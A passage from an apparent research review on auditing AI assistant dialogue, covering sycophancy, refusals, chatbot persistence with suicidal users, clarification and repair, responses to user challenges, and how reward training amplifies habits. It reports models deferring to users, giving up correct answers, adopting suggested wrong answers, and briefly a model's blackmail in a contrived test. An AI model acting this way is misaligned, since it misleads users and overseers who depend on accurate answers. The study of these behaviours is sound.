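Among Chinese speakers, the ratings fell significantly only when the response affirmed the statement first and then pushed back indirectly. The researchers don't explain this, and it could be chance. If they divided the participants equally, each combination of language and response type had only about 25 people.

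The experiment also left out the most useful comparison for judging turn shape, which was explicit refutation with an affirming preface, as in the softened answer about bats. The researchers considered testing it, but the models produced too few examples. The results suggest that vague corrections often fail, but they don't show whether a friendly opening weakens a clear correction.

The way a turn opens may affect the rest of it. As an attempted remedy, the researchers made responses begin with "Wait a minute". Models then pushed back more often and used less praise and confirmation, though some also objected to more true statements. People say "wait" before correcting themselves or someone else, so the phrase may have led the models to continue as a person would after saying it. Opening praise could have the opposite effect, but the researchers didn't test that.

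### Disagreeing gently without giving way

A reply can be softened without changing its verdict, so an auditor who counts every softener as sycophancy will overcount. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied replies to Reddit users who described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. The most popular human replies said they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote those replies to acknowledge the poster's view and sound less harsh, keeping the same verdict in 97.9% of cases. The rewritten replies scored considerably higher on existing measures of sycophancy, which count features such as validation and indirectness.

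In an experiment with 200 people, readers generally preferred the rewritten human replies, rating them 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gain was slightly larger among participants who thought the person was in the wrong, so sympathy for that person doesn't explain it. Participants also thought the person would be more likely to listen. But Isley and colleagues asked for predictions and preferences, and didn't test whether anyone changed their behaviour.

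To measure whether models deferred to the user, they presented the same conflict once from the user's point of view and once in the third person. A score of 0.5 means the model's verdict favoured the user no more in the first version than in the second. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. By this measure, the newer models were hardly deferential, though the test covers only moral conflicts and one kind of pressure. The section "How assistants ask for clarification and respond to correction" covers another kind, in which a user challenges an answer.

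Asking an assistant for a softer tone can still change its verdict. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model wrote its judgment first and then revised only the wording, the score was 0.48. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed a similar but smaller effect. Tone and judgment can therefore be separated, but a developer who asks for a warmer tone may also get more agreement.

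### When the assistant refuses

Assistants soften their refusals much less than one would expect from how they disagree. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and coded the form of the refusals, drawing partly on research into how people refuse. The models refused explicitly in 90% of cases. Only 3% of refusals began with an explanation that delayed the "no", and none contained a hedge.

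Other features of a dispreferred response were common. In 70% of refusals, the model gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request could cause. In 55%, it offered to help with something else, and in 39% it provided a safer alternative. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

Li and colleagues contrast this blunt style with human refusals, which protect the other person's face. But much of the research on human refusals concerns invitations and everyday requests. Someone whose neighbour asks for help hurting a person probably wouldn't begin by thanking the neighbour. A blunt refusal may suit such a request better, and it makes the answer clear to the user.

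The same bluntness is harder to defend when the user is in distress. Around 40% of refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm described the request as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that people with such thoughts may already feel ashamed, and that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. The researchers didn't ask users how the refusals affected them.

### When the user refuses

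Users also refuse, and the sequence has at least three parts: the assistant offers or recommends something, the user declines, and the assistant's next turn drops the matter, repeats it or responds to the user's reason. Coding only the first part would miss most of what happened in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, the study of suicidal conversations mentioned earlier. The study tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026.

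Each chatbot had 150 scripted conversations, which opened with a statement of suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, for example by writing "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The script sent another of its ten refusals only if the chatbot's reply still contained a recommendation. The script ended by changing the subject to medieval history.

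All 17 chatbots recommended help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. They differed widely in how long they persisted after a refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, compared with 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer chatbot persisted less.

The number of refusals withstood is a poor summary of how a chatbot responded, as these five examples show.

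| Chatbot | Still recommended help after ten refusals | Asked about safety in replies to refusals | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 78.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.3% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending help almost at once, but it always asked about safety and usually recommended help again later. DeepSeek V4 Pro also stopped quickly and almost never recommended help again. An audit that recorded only whether the chatbot respected the refusal would group Claude and DeepSeek together.

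An assistant has good reasons to persist when someone declines a crisis line. The person could die if the assistant drops the subject, a risk that doesn't arise when someone declines peeling tips. The researchers note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, so a first refusal is expected and doesn't settle the matter. Suicide prevention courses for the public also teach people to persuade the person at risk to accept help.

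Severity affected the chatbots' responses, though only slightly at first. They kept to their recommendation through an average of 3.01 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.27 after a statement of intent. After the change of subject, they returned to the recommendation in 40.0% of the passive cases and 68.4% of those involving intent. This variation with the danger to the user suggests that the return served a purpose, although an unprompted return to an earlier topic would look like an artifact in a casual conversation.

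Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. When a user said they would rather keep talking to the chatbot, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." In conversation analysis, quick and plain acceptance is the preferred response to such a wish, but this reply also accepts a role that the training courses advise people to pass to others.

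Repeating the recommendation in the same form isn't much better, because it ignores the reason the user often gave for refusing, such as "No one has or will understand me". The chatbots rarely asked about such reasons, though this finding may not account for replies that addressed a reason without asking a question. The script never let the simulated user soften or reverse a refusal, so the study can't show which kind of persistence would lead a real person to seek help. The researchers leave open how persistent a chatbot should be.

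## How assistants ask for clarification and respond to correction

The chatbots that urged suicidal users to seek help rarely asked why a user had refused help. Assistants also seldom ask what a user means by an unclear request. When a user doubts an answer, some assistants back down too easily and others almost never do. Conversation analysts study clarification and correction together, as forms of repair.

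### How people repair trouble

A repair has a trouble source, an initiation that marks it as a problem and, if the repair succeeds, a solution. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks separate who starts a repair from who completes it, which gives four combinations. Speakers can do both themselves, as when they break off to replace a word. A speaker can also start a repair that a listener completes, as when the speaker can't think of Mr Watts's first name and the listener supplies "Dan Watts". Or a listener can start a repair that the speaker completes. In one recording, Ken mentions a waiter, Al asks "Waiter?", and Ken replies "Waitress, sorry". Finally, listeners can do both by correcting the speaker outright, but this is rare.

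Chances to start a repair come in a fixed order. The speaker can start one during the turn or just after it, the listener can in the next turn, and the speaker can again in the turn after that. Listeners normally wait for the speaker to finish. In a recorded game of tag, Steven counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten", and Susan lets him finish before she questions the eleven. He repeats the mistake, Nancy asks "Eleven?", and he finally says "Seven, eight, nine, ten". Neither girl tells him the right number, though both presumably know it.

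Speakers get the first chances to correct themselves, and listeners mostly use their own turn to point to the problem, a pattern called the preference for self-correction. When listeners do supply a correction, they tend to soften it, as in "Quail, I think". Schegloff and colleagues reason that someone who understood a turn well enough to correct it could simply have replied to it, so a correction often comes across as disagreement. They note that children and other learners are a likely exception, since people seem to correct them more freely. A user who asks an assistant for facts may be in a similar position, so a plain correction from an assistant isn't necessarily a fault.

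Sometimes a speaker learns of a misunderstanding only from the reply. At a civil defence headquarters, a press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open, and he starts pointing out shelters. "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads," she says. He says "Oh!" and starts again with the roads. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, calls this kind of correction *third-position repair*. It comes third, after the misunderstood turn and the reply that reveals the misunderstanding.

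These repairs have up to four parts, in a regular order. The speaker typically begins with "no". If the listener has apologised for something that wasn't a complaint, the speaker may accept the apology. The speaker then rejects the misreading ("I don't mean X") and makes the repair itself, often beginning "I mean". This may involve repeating the original turn more clearly, rewording it, contrasting it with the misreading, explaining it or giving specific examples. The listener can then respond afresh. Schegloff considers this the last regular opportunity to restore a shared understanding. It depends on a reply that shows how the listener took the turn, so an assistant that covers every possible reading of a request makes a misreading harder to spot.

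The repair system is very similar across languages. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) draws on 48.5 hours of recorded conversation between relatives and friends in 12 languages from eight families, including Argentine Sign Language. It reports 2,053 cases in which a listener started a repair, or one every 1.4 minutes. Three types of initiation made up 92% of cases on average. With an *open request*, such as "Huh?", the listener signals only that there is a problem. With a *restricted request*, such as "Who?", the listener asks about one part of the turn. With a *restricted offer*, such as "She had a boy?", the listener proposes an understanding for the speaker to confirm.

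People chose the most specific type of repair initiation they could. They were much more likely to use an open request when noise, overlapping talk or another activity had interfered. More specific initiations take more effort from the listener but save the speaker work. A whole repair was on average about as long as the turn it fixed. By this standard, "Could you provide more details?" is a poor question for an assistant to ask about a clearly typed message, because no noise has hidden the words and the question leaves the user to work out what is missing.

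### What repair looks like in a chat log

An auditor has to establish whose turn contains the trouble before deciding what kind of repair follows. The examples below are invented.

| Whose turn contains the trouble | Who starts the repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | The user, before sending | Deletes "boil an egg" and types "poach an egg" |
| The user's | The assistant, in the next turn | "Do you want a soft or a firm yolk?" |
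| The user's | The user, after seeing the answer | "No, I meant duck eggs" |
| The assistant's | The assistant, in the same turn | "Seven minutes, or rather six for a small egg" |
| The assistant's | The user, in a later turn | "Are you sure it's seven?" |

The log doesn't record the first kind, so it makes users look less inclined to correct themselves than they are. When a user responds to an answer with "No, I meant duck eggs," they have repaired their own request and need a new answer. A user who responds with "Are you sure it's seven?" is instead questioning the assistant's answer, and the assistant may be right to stand by it.

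Written repair can also come later than spoken repair. In the conversation about eggs, the user waits until turn 7 to ask about an ambiguity in turn 2. In speech, listeners almost always raise such problems in the next turn. In *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space*, Ekberg describes a rare instance of trouble coming up after all the usual opportunities. A chat user can scroll up at any time. People writing online may also leave a repair unfinished, which *Conversational repairs on Reddit* describes as common on that site. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a user who stops asking has understood.

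### How often assistants ask

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, measured how users and assistants establish mutual understanding, a process called grounding. They compared three sets of English conversations: 55,344 from Bing Chat, 13,100 from WildChat and 490 from MultiWOZ. The first two sets contain conversations between people and OpenAI models, while in MultiWOZ one person played the assistant and another the user. GPT-4o-mini labelled a subset of the messages by their function in the conversation. The section "How reliable the coding is" covers agreement on such labels.

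They report that models were three times less likely than humans to start clarification and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests. The humans in both comparisons were the users talking to the models, not human assistants. Users clarified something in 6% of their turns and models in 2%. In MultiWOZ, where people played the assistant, the assistants also clarified in 2% of their turns, and the users in 3%. The models therefore clarified about as often as human assistants did, and the gap was threefold because their users clarified more often than MultiWOZ users did.

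The follow-up figure also partly reflects the different roles of users and assistants. Shaikh and colleagues count "Can you make it longer?" as a follow-up, which a user has far more reason to write than an assistant. Still, users in MultiWOZ made only 1.7 times as many follow-ups as the human assistants, compared with 15.6 times as many in the conversations with models. This suggests that models do behave differently from human assistants, although MultiWOZ consists of tasks such as hotel bookings, where an assistant has to ask for dates and numbers. The researchers warn that the differences between tasks make direct comparison difficult.

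A more telling difference is that models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, while the people playing the assistant did so in 5% of theirs. A long answer can make a clarifying question unnecessary by covering several readings of the request, but the user then has to find the relevant part.

Users of the models also repaired or reworded their requests more often, in about 23% of their turns compared with 7% in MultiWOZ. Among people who used WildChat more than once, 10.7% of sessions began with a correction or rewording of a request from the previous half hour. An auditor who reads one conversation at a time would miss these restarts.

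In WildChat, the chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding also rose from 12% to 30% if their previous message had done so. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, but a difficult task could equally well cause both problems. To show that the first failure leads to the second, a researcher would have to give users the same task with and without an early misunderstanding.

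These low rates are compatible with complaints that ChatGPT ends every message with a question, because a question like "Would you like some tips on peeling?" doesn't clarify anything about the request. Counting question marks in a log is therefore a poor way to measure clarification. Each message also seems to have received only one label, so a long answer that ended with an offer may have been counted only as too long.

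Assistants can also ask too many clarification questions. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite research in which models produced more of these questions than people did, and kept producing more as the conversation advanced. Many of the questions were generic, but users prefer specific ones. Auditors should therefore record what each question is about and whether the answer would change the assistant's response.

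### The RIFTS benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues used the WildChat data to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages. It tests whether a model asks a question when one is needed and refrains when it isn't. The researchers used a model rather than people to decide which messages needed a question. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to predict from a message alone what the user would do after the reply, and kept the messages for which its prediction was both correct and confident.

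If the prediction was that the user would have to correct the assistant or ask for clarification, the model under test should ask for clarification first. If the user was likely to build on the answer, the model should make a follow-up request. Otherwise, it should do neither. For example, "I need to remove a heart" calls for clarification, while "Join now, Supplier! or Supplier, Join us! which one is better?" needs only an answer.

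Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, averaged 23.2% accuracy, below the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three options. They almost never asked questions, so they were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and about 2% of the time when one was.

The overall score, though, is a poor measure of how well a model judges when to ask for clarification. Based on the test set's counts, a model that never asked would score 24%, and one that always asked would score 50%. The researchers' remedy, which used a prediction model to decide when to instruct Llama 3.1 8B to ask, scored 54.5%. This is only slightly better than always asking, and the remedy had an advantage because a similar prediction model had selected the test messages. A developer who trained directly on the overall score could produce an assistant that asks for clarification every time.

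Some of the expected answers are also debatable. RIFTS requires clarification after "What causes tailbone pain?", but a short list of common causes would help most people, and they could then add details. The prediction model was weak before the researchers selected its best cases, scoring 0.61 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The published scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show how often current assistants ask. Anyone rerunning the benchmark should report the categories separately, because a newer model could double the overall score just by asking more often.

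### When a user challenges an answer

Lachenmaier and colleagues tested how models ask for clarification and respond to correction, using 5,111 maths questions, 2,600 of them unsolvable. In one unsolvable question, Faye arranges her pencils and crayons in 16 rows with −6 crayons in each, and the model has to work out how many crayons she has. A person would probably ask whether the minus sign was a mistake. GPT-4o pointed out that the number couldn't be negative, treated it as 6 and answered 96. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered −96 without comment.

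After each of the five models had answered every question, the researchers replied in three ways, each in a separate copy of the conversation. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure that its particular answer was correct, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it wasn't the right answer to any of the solvable questions. This produced 76,665 further responses.

In the table, a model handled an unsolvable question properly if its final answer gave no number and said or implied that no numerical answer existed. The ranges cover the three challenges.

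| Model | Solvable questions answered correctly at first | Correct answers kept after a challenge | Wrong answers to solvable questions corrected after a challenge | Unsolvable questions handled properly, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% | 41%, then 40% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% | 45%, then 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% | 42%, then 48% |
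| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63.1–92.2% | Up to 62.1% | 40%, then 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% | 18%, then 54% |

When challenged, GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept their answers, right or wrong. The distilled DeepSeek model, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's larger R1, often abandoned correct ones. On solvable questions, it also corrected most of its mistakes, but it had made so few that, by these figures, it lost roughly ten correct answers for every wrong one it fixed. On unsolvable questions, where most of its first answers were wrong, changing its answers so readily tripled its success rate.

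A single measure of firmness therefore can't rank these models. A user with a solvable problem was better off with GPT-4o, while a user who had left out necessary information could get more by challenging DeepSeek. Users generally don't know which situation they are in, or how their assistant tends to react to a challenge.

The sizes of some effects are uncertain. In the paper's appendix, average accuracy on solvable questions across the three challenges is 37% for DeepSeek and 40% for Mistral. But the correct answers the models kept would by themselves put accuracy at about 59% for DeepSeek and 62% for Mistral. By either set of figures, both models abandoned many correct answers. The correction rates for the strongest models are based on very few cases, since Claude got only about 50 solvable questions wrong. Some of those answers may have been right, because the researchers removed 89 questions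 with unclear or disputable official answers and could have missed others.

The type of challenge also mattered. DeepSeek kept the fewest correct answers after a bare "Are you sure?" and the most after "Shouldn't it be 36?" It apparently wasn't just adopting the user's suggestion, because on solvable questions it answered 36 only about twice as often when the user proposed it as when the user didn't, compared with about 35 times as often for Mistral.

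Claude resisted the suggestion when it could check the answer, keeping 98% of its correct solutions. On unsolvable questions, it gave the suggested answer, 36, in 1,127 of 2,600 cases. In some of these cases, Claude may have treated 36 as new information from the user, which would be reasonable if a number was missing from the question. But Claude was less likely to recognise an unsolvable question after this suggestion than after the other two challenges. GPT-4o almost never adopted the suggested number.

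Most models warned users about some of the unsolvable questions they tried to answer. Claude mentioned the problem in 69.7% of those cases, GPT-4o in 60.4% and Phi-4 in 42.2%. These figures come from a simple classifier with 75% accuracy, so small differences between models are unreliable. The five models gave some sign of a problem on roughly 60% to 80% of all the unsolvable questions, including those they handled properly. A benchmark that scored only the final answer would miss these warnings, and a hurried user might miss them too.

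The prompt probably also encouraged guessing, because its instruction to put the final answer in a box implies that the problem has one. People don't usually ask for this when they chat with an assistant about a maths problem, so the models might have questioned more of the problems in ordinary use.

Lachenmaier and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify which model had written a response. The classifiers were right 59% of the time for first answers and 85% for responses to a challenge. The models therefore differed more in how they responded to a challenge than in how they first answered, so comparing only first answers would miss much of the difference.

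### Who does the repair

Pütz and Esposito (2024) argue in *Performance without understanding* that a model can respond suitably to a correction without having understood it. They tested ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. In one conversation, a user wrote, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke," and ChatGPT assumed that the violin had broken. The researchers then tried several replies to this answer.

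When the user explained that the bottle had broken, not the violin, ChatGPT apologised and described the accident correctly. When the user wrote only that "the other thing" broke and left pieces of glass, it apologised again but said that someone had dropped a bottle. In a third version, the user mentioned the glass without objecting to anything, and ChatGPT switched to the bottle without acknowledging its mistake. Pütz and Esposito point out that the successful responses reused the user's own words. They conclude that the user does the repair and that the result is right only by accident.

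In another conversation, ChatGPT said that 9791 is not a prime number, although it is. When asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and said the number was prime. When asked "Are you now sure?", it apologised again and returned to its first answer, citing a multiplication that gives 9797. An auditor who stopped after the first challenge would have recorded a successful correction.

The examples show unreliable repair, but they are weaker evidence that a model understands nothing, because they come from a handful of conversations with an old model and a person might also confuse who dropped what. The software supplies the whole conversation each time the model writes, so a model can use the later mention of glass to reinterpret "it", as this one did, although the researchers argue that the system doesn't reconsider its earlier interpretation. A better test would reword many corrections without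 changing their meaning, then count how often the response fits the original message.

A useful audit measures how much of the solution the user had to supply. A user who says "No, the bottle broke" gives the model the answer, but after "that's not what I meant" the model has to find another reading itself. An assistant that succeeds only when given the answer depends heavily on the user. Pütz and Esposito suggest teaching people to communicate more effectively with these systems. That could help, but it would leave users responsible for spotting errors in subjects they know little about.

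*The Art of Repair in Human-Agent Conversations* examines how people manage repair at work, using 21 real chats from various occupations. It identifies six kinds of initiation: errors, dissatisfactions, apologies, shortcomings, implicit signals and contextualization. It also distinguishes ways of classifying, specifying and managing trouble, and describes three overall processes: improving a result in stages, establishing common ground and checking what was received. It treats repair as an ordinary part of collaborative work, not just a reaction to a system's failure.

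A request for a shorter draft may not mean that anything went wrong, because people often discover what they want by seeing an attempt. A coder who counted every revision as a failure would penalise assistants for long, productive conversations. Searching only for words such as "wrong" would miss the implicit signals. The taxonomy is best used as a list of things to look for, since its 25 categories come from 21 chats, far too few to show how common each one is.

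### Reward or limited ability

A shortage of clarifying questions could come from reward training, since raters may never see the benefit of asking. The experiments show that inability to ask isn't the main obstacle, because an added instruction raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on RIFTS from about 24% to 54.5%. Models also sometimes notice a problem and answer anyway. In its response about the negative crayons, GPT-4o described the problem and then resolved it itself instead of asking.

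But pretraining may also explain that choice. Shaikh and colleagues cite evidence that even models without instruction training tend to carry out instructions, probably because pretraining text contains so many examples. Lachenmaier and colleagues consider RLHF a plausible reason that models answer unsolvable questions, but they didn't test it. The section "Testing whether reward training caused a pattern" describes an experiment on preference optimization and clarification.

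An assistant may give up a correct answer for several reasons too. Raters may have rewarded agreement with users. The model could also have learned the habit from ordinary conversation, where people often lead up to disagreement with questions such as "Are you sure?" and the speakers who are asked may frequently change their minds. Or the model may be unstable and would have given a different answer on a second attempt even if nobody had doubted the first.

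The results fit different explanations for different models. Mistral's frequent switch to 36 looks like deference, whereas DeepSeek's changes after a bare "Are you sure?" could reflect instability. A model that keeps a wrong answer may be unable to find its mistake, or its developer may have trained it to resist pressure. It is similarly hard to tell why the models in NC-Bench usually rephrased when asked to repeat themselves.

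Two inexpensive controls would narrow down the possible causes. Researchers could ask each model the same question several times in new conversations to see how much its answers vary without a challenge. They could also replace "Are you sure?" with "Please solve it again", which requests another attempt without expressing doubt. If a model abandons correct answers equally often after both prompts, deference to the user is an unlikely cause. If it does so only after "Are you sure?", researchers would still need to compare versions of the model from before and after preference optimization to tell whether that training caused the behavior.

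## Testing whether reward training caused a pattern

When an assistant explains how to boil an egg and then asks "Would you like some tips on peeling?", the transcript doesn't show where the habit came from. At least six causes could produce the same words.

### The rival causes

The model may have learned to make offers from pretraining text, such as call-centre transcripts, or from its fine-tuning demonstrations. Raters may have preferred answers with offers, or the reward model may have scored offers more highly than the raters' choices justified. The system prompt may include an instruction to suggest follow-ups. The company may also have wanted offers and used one of these routes to get them, for instance by telling raters to favour answers that suggest a next step.

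A reward model can affect a product even without further training. Some systems generate several responses and send only the one the reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-N. An assistant that works this way could make more offers than its underlying model does.

Fine-tuning demonstrations are easy to underestimate as a cause. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied odd traits in a version of Google's Gemini trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and traced two of them, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the teacher model that wrote the demonstrations. An auditor who compared only the pretrained model with the finished assistant might have blamed reward training for both.

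Neither the explanation of over-answering in NC-Bench nor OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update separated these causes.

### How a small advantage becomes a habit

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in reward into a chance of winning a comparison. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

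A response's chance of winning a comparison is the logistic function of its reward minus the other response's reward, so equal rewards give each a 50% chance. Suppose an offer adds 0.2 to the reward of any answer. The answer with the offer then wins about 55% of comparisons against the same answer without it. A researcher would need nearly 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this advantage from a coin toss at the usual 5% significance level.

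In the training that follows, the penalty for drifting from the starting version, called the reference model, is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A smaller β allows more drift. The best possible result of this training has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to analyse how behaviours spread:

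P′(y) = P(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

P(y) is the reference model's probability of giving response y to a particular prompt, and P′(y) is the probability after training. Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. (Shapira and colleagues define β the other way up, so their 10 is 0.1 here.)

With β at 0.1, an extra 0.2 in reward multiplies the odds of an offer by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the reference model ends 10% of its answers with an offer, training raises the odds from 10:90 to about 74:90, or about 45% of answers. The table shows how the result changes with β and the starting rate for the same extra reward of 0.2.

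| Answers ending with an offer before training | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

These figures are for training that reaches the optimum, which real training only approximates, and for answers that are equally good apart from the offers. They show that a slight preference among raters is enough to make offers a habit.

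The second assumption matters a great deal. Shapira and colleagues prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than the responses that don't. This can happen even when their average reward is lower, because the exponential gives much more weight to the responses with the highest rewards. Suppose nine in ten offers lower the reward by 0.1, while one in ten is useful and raises it by 0.5. On average, an offer then lowers the reward by 0.04. With β at 0.1, training would still increase the share of answers containing offers from 10% to about 63%, and nearly all of those offers would be useful. A developer who saw only the increase could mistake an improvement for an artifact.

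Shapira and colleagues also tested their theory on sycophancy. They found that reward models often scored agreeing with a false belief higher than correcting it, and that this gap predicted which way behaviour changed. They didn't study how turns open or close, but their theorem applies to any behaviour a coder can mark as present or absent.

The formula also shows that a pattern can depend on both pretraining and reward training, because multiplying the odds has no effect if the reference model never makes offers. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), researchers varied the starting probability directly by preparing three versions of a model that produced a target behaviour, such as an exact string of text, at different rates before reinforcement learning began. An auditor could do the same with offers and compare the results with the rows of the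 table.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked changes inside models during training and found that they were small, gradual and concentrated in features related to formatting. Directly adjusting those features recovered around 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training mainly brought out abilities the models already had. If so, models may have learned the closing offer from call-centre transcripts, and the reward may have made them use it more often.

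### Habits that the reward never targeted

Reward training can make a habit more common even if neither the raters nor the reward model favours it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. With four options, following such suggestions earns more reward than guessing, so a reward that accurately scores correctness can still teach a model that struggles with arithmetic to defer to suggested answers.

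Soubki and colleagues show that the change in a trait at each training step equals a covariance:

change in average trait level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the training step multiplies that response's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average value. For training to increase the trait, the trait only has to occur more often in the responses that training makes more likely.

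Offers could spread in the same way. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are thorough and half are brief, and thorough answers score 0.2 higher. Offers don't affect the score, but they end 18% of the thorough answers and 2% of the brief ones, or 10% overall. With β at 0.1, thorough answers rise to 88% of the total, and the share of answers ending in offers rises to 16%. Reward training caused this increase even though nobody preferred an offer and deleting one would not change an answer's score.

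### The closest existing experiment

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing how reward training affects turns. It looked at three actions that help people establish mutual understanding: asking a follow-up question, asking for clarification, and acknowledging what someone has said with a turn such as "I see".

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations. At each of the expert's turns, they gave a model everything said so far and had it write the expert's next turn, so the human and the model responded to the same context. GPT-4 then labelled both turns. GPT-3.5's turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain one of the three actions.

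To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, and saved ten checkpoints, or intermediate versions, during supervised fine-tuning and ten more during DPO. They tested each checkpoint on the emotional support conversations, using Cohen's kappa to measure how closely the model matched the human supporters in where it performed each action. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

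Agreement showed no trend during fine-tuning but fell over the course of DPO, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarification. These correlations measure how steadily agreement fell, not how far. The published figures for one fine-tuned and one DPO version of the model give a better idea of the size of the drop.

| Action | Share of human turns | Share after fine-tuning | Share after DPO | Kappa after fine-tuning | Kappa after DPO |
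|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Clarification | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The DPO model produced more acknowledgements than either the fine-tuned model or the humans, but placed them less like the humans did. An audit that counted only how often the model said "I understand" would have shown an improvement. The three actions together rose from about 33% to 36% of turns. For this model, then, the paper's conclusion that preference optimization reduces such actions holds only for follow-up questions. The clarification figures mean little because they are probably based on about five and ten turns.

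Agreement between people is a realistic upper limit for the model's agreement with people. A separate comparison between humans found a kappa of 0.36 for follow-up questions, 0.30 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarification. The fine-tuned model's 0.27 for acknowledgements was therefore close to human level before DPO lowered it. There is often more than one good place to say "I see", so a low kappa doesn't mean that a particular turn was a mistake.

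Several features of the design weaken the causal claim. The researchers began DPO from the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest agreement, which may have scored well partly by luck, so some decline was likely anyway. The ten checkpoints came from a single run and neighbouring ones are similar, so the significance tests overstate the evidence. The confidence intervals for the two versions in the table overlap for all three actions. The fine-tuning checkpoints all date from after fine-tuning had begun, so if the model learned a habit from the first tenth of the demonstrations, they would show no trend.

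Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback, and again training affected where the three actions came much more than how often they occurred. After PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, the actions became 7.0% less frequent on average, while agreement on their placement fell by 39.0%. After DPO, the declines were 12.1% and 42.5%.

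The researchers also examined the preference data they had used for Mistral. Assistant responses contained a question in 13.77% of the preferred examples and 18.35% of the rejected ones. This fits the decline in follow-up questions, although the responses with questions may have been rejected for other reasons. The count covered any question, including offers such as "Would you like an example?", so training on these data would, if anything, make such endings rarer. That is evidence against the idea that reward training always produces closing offers. If a developer's model makes more offers, the developer must have used different data or the offers must have another cause.

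DPO can also push a model towards asking for clarification. *It Depends* (2025) trained a model on about 1,370 preferred responses to questions, some of them ambiguous, and roughly a fifth of those responses asked for clarification. The trained model asked for clarification and hedged more often in all five languages tested. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the preference data, not the algorithm.

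*Grounding Gaps* tested models from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Nobody seems to have repeated its checkpoint comparison with assistants from 2025 or 2026.

### A stronger design

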